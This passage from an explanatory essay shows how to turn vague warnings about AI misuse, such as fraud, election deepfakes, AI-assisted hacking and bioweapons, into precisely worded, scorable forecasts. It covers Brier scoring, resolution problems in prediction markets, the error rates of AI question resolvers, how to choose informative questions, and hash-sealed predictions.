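| Log of changes | A public page with every version and its date |

If banks' rules don't change and losses pass both marks, the 70% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.3², or 0.09. If the rules don't change but losses miss either mark, it gets 0.7², or 0.49. A sceptic who gave 10% would score 0.81 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. An observer who started out thinking the warner and the sceptic equally likely to be right should give the warner a probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.1), or about 88%, in the first case, and 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, in the second. One result won't settle who understands fraud, but either of them could lose credibility.

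The choice of source matters as much as the threshold. Fortune's *What a fool I was* (2026), an Associated Press report, put reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion, while estimates of the real total ran above $500 billion a year. Many victims never complain. The forecast above is about what people report to the FBI, and its author has to say so, because Metaculus by default assumes that a question asks for the true answer and that the source is only a way to find it.

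### One line for each case

The same method works, in shorter form, on a claim from each case. These versions leave the edge cases to the fine print, as Metaculus recommends, and their probabilities are again invented.

| Claim | One-line version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could help people mass-produce spam and fake news | By December 31, 2020, outside investigators will have documented at least five spam or propaganda campaigns that used GPT-2: 30% | Apparently no |
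| Criminals or hostile states could use deepfakes to hijack the British election | The Alan Turing Institute will confirm at least 50 viral cases of AI disinformation during the 2024 campaign: 40% | No, it confirmed 16 |
| Hackers will "highly likely" use AI-powered malware against critical infrastructure by 2028 | By November 3, 2028, investigators will publish evidence of ransomware that queried a language model while attacking British critical infrastructure: 80% | Open |
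| "The timeline is not years, it is months" | By June 22, 2027, the five agencies will have published technical reports on at least ten break-ins in which AI agents chose and ran the commands: 60% | Open |
| AI may "fill in all the missing pieces" for bioweapons in two to three years | By July 25, 2026, a registered trial will find at least 20% of novices with AI, and under 8% without it, finishing the core laboratory tasks: 30% | No, the 2025 trial found 5.2% with AI |
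| OpenAI "cannot rule out" Critical hacking abilities in Astra | By September 7, 2026, Astra will break into at least five of ten hardened systems on a list published today: 60% | Unknown, since OpenAI described one browser and one operating system |

Some of these lines are much narrower than the warnings they replace, and whoever issued the warnings might reject them. That would be useful too. If the NCSC rejected its line, for example, it would have to say what it means by "AI-powered".

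### How well written criteria hold up

Careful wording reduces disputes but doesn't end them. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, for less than $100 a dish. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the terms didn't make clear what "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to interpret them.

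Prediction markets, where people trade on the outcome of events, have the same trouble. In 2025 traders on Polymarket staked well over $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. The rules relied on credible reporting and didn't define a suit. Zelensky went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and trousers that some news outlets called a suit. Polymarket leaves disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, who can have bets of their own, and they decided the outfit wasn't a suit.

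Bosse and colleagues measured how often such failures occur when AI agents write and settle the questions. The agents drafted 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after checking for ambiguity, triviality and duplicates, so a company should expect to discard most of its first drafts. In a sample of 100 questions that an expert settled by hand, the AI resolver answered two wrongly and failed to annul two others. Bosse and colleagues put the resolver's error rate at about 5%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. They estimate that about 4% of the questions need annulling, but their interval reaches 8.4%, so the difference from Metaculus could be due to chance.

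A resolver with a 5% error rate can make accurate forecasters look overconfident when they give high probabilities. If events they call 90% likely do happen 90% of the time, and the resolver reverses one answer in twenty, only 86% of those events will be recorded as having happened.

The agents had the most trouble confirming that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The answer was in a searchable database, which most AI agents handle badly, and a lack of news coverage didn't show that the names hadn't been added. Many predictions of misuse raise the same difficulty because the resolver has to establish, for example, that fewer than five campaigns took place. Asking what a named report will contain avoids this, with "no" as the answer if the report lists fewer. The expert took 13 minutes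 per question on average, just inside Metaculus's limit, and as long as 55 minutes on some questions.

### Choosing questions worth asking

A precisely worded question is still useless if its answer wouldn't change anyone's mind. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find questions whose answers would. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and which events would change that estimate a lot. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of the extinction risk.

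A question's score, its value of information, depends on both of those answers. Suppose you put the chance of a disaster at 1%, and an event with a 10% chance of happening would raise that to 5%. If the event doesn't happen, your estimate should drop to about 0.56% to stay consistent, so the answer will change your estimate by 0.8 percentage points on average. An event that would raise your estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening will change it by about 0.1 points on average. The actual measure is more elaborate, but it gives the first kind of question a higher score for the same reason.

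Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Concrete harms were the subject of 20% of the interview questions, compared with 7% on the platforms. One of these harm questions makes a vague fear countable. It resolves yes if, among other possibilities, AI systems in some country keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

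The evidence is thin, because only eight people rated the questions and the topic was extinction, not fraud or hacking. The method also takes a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview next time. A company could try a simpler version by asking a few worried employees and a few outside sceptics what event in the next two years would change their minds. It should include the sceptics because the Forecasting Research Institute found in its adversarial collaboration that the two groups care about different evidence. The worried group's most informative questions were mostly about whether researchers can align AI with human intentions, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm.

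Other people can then forecast the chosen questions. Metaculus has opened several of the extinction questions to the public. The Forecasting Research Institute assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters on AI progress and bioweapons, and in November 2025 it introduced a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. If a company published a panel's median next to its own number, readers could score the company's forecast against the panel's. None of the companies in these cases provided a rival forecast.

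### Objections to exact wording

The most common objection is that a precisely worded prediction can measure something other than the harm people fear, and the fraud forecast has this fault. Altman feared AI-generated voices that fool banks, but IC3 has no category for that. Its closest figure, $360 million lost to account takeovers, comes with a warning about criminals who fool customers by posing as their bank.

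According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a proxy like this is acceptable if you can learn a good deal from it about what you care about. Metaculus gives the example of whether the United States will decline as a world power, which even a clairvoyant couldn't answer. It suggests asking instead whether the country will lose first place in the IMF's GDP ranking, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will pass 200% of GDP.

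For fraud, a second question could concern fake family emergencies, in which criminals clone a relative's voice. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams in 2025, so a forecast of $50 million for 2027 would commit the forecaster to a nearly tenfold rise. A third could ask how many banks still accept a voice as proof of identity. Nobody seems to publish that number, but the Federal Reserve, where Altman was speaking, could survey the banks it supervises. The forecaster should also say beforehand how many of the three forecasts must fail before he withdraws the word "crisis", because otherwise he could claim to be right if any one of them came true.

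Each set also needs a plain-language claim to go with it, because few people will read thirteen rows of criteria. For example, "We expect reported losses to impersonation fraud to double by 2027, and we put the chance at 70%" is short enough for a headline and includes the number, which the NCSC left out of its own headline.

A second objection is that people game any measure that matters to them. A company could keep its count of misuse low by looking for less of it, and a security agency could grade incidents more strictly in a bad year. Using a source that the forecaster doesn't control prevents the crudest gaming, and asking a set of questions makes gaming harder because someone would have to manipulate several unrelated figures. Prizes and bets can also give people a reason to commit crimes. Metaculus discourages questions that would do this if the stakes were high enough, and a large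 market on hospital ransomware would be an example. Forecasters can be scored in points instead.

The third objection is the most serious for biology and hacking. An attacker would learn where to start from a precise prediction about which step of weapon-making AI will simplify first. Metaculus won't publish questions that carry a significant risk of this kind.

When the details of a prediction could help an attacker, forecasters can seal it. They publish a hash of the full text, as Anthropic did for its unpublished reports on software flaws, and release the text once it is safe. The probability and the deadline can stay public because they don't help attackers. A company might announce, "Sealed prediction 4 concerns one laboratory step. We give it a 25% chance of coming true by December 31, 2027, and we will open it by March 31, 2028."

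The author should add a long random string to each prediction before hashing it, because an attacker can guess a short sentence with few possible wordings by hashing thousands of candidates and looking for a match. The author should also number the predictions and promise to open all of them. Otherwise, a company could seal twenty predictions, each with an even chance of coming true, open only the ten or so that do, and appear never to be wrong.

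Some texts will never be safe to make public. A company can give those to an outside resolver with the necessary clearance, such as the AI Security Institute, much as the NCSC could share its criteria in confidence with Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee.
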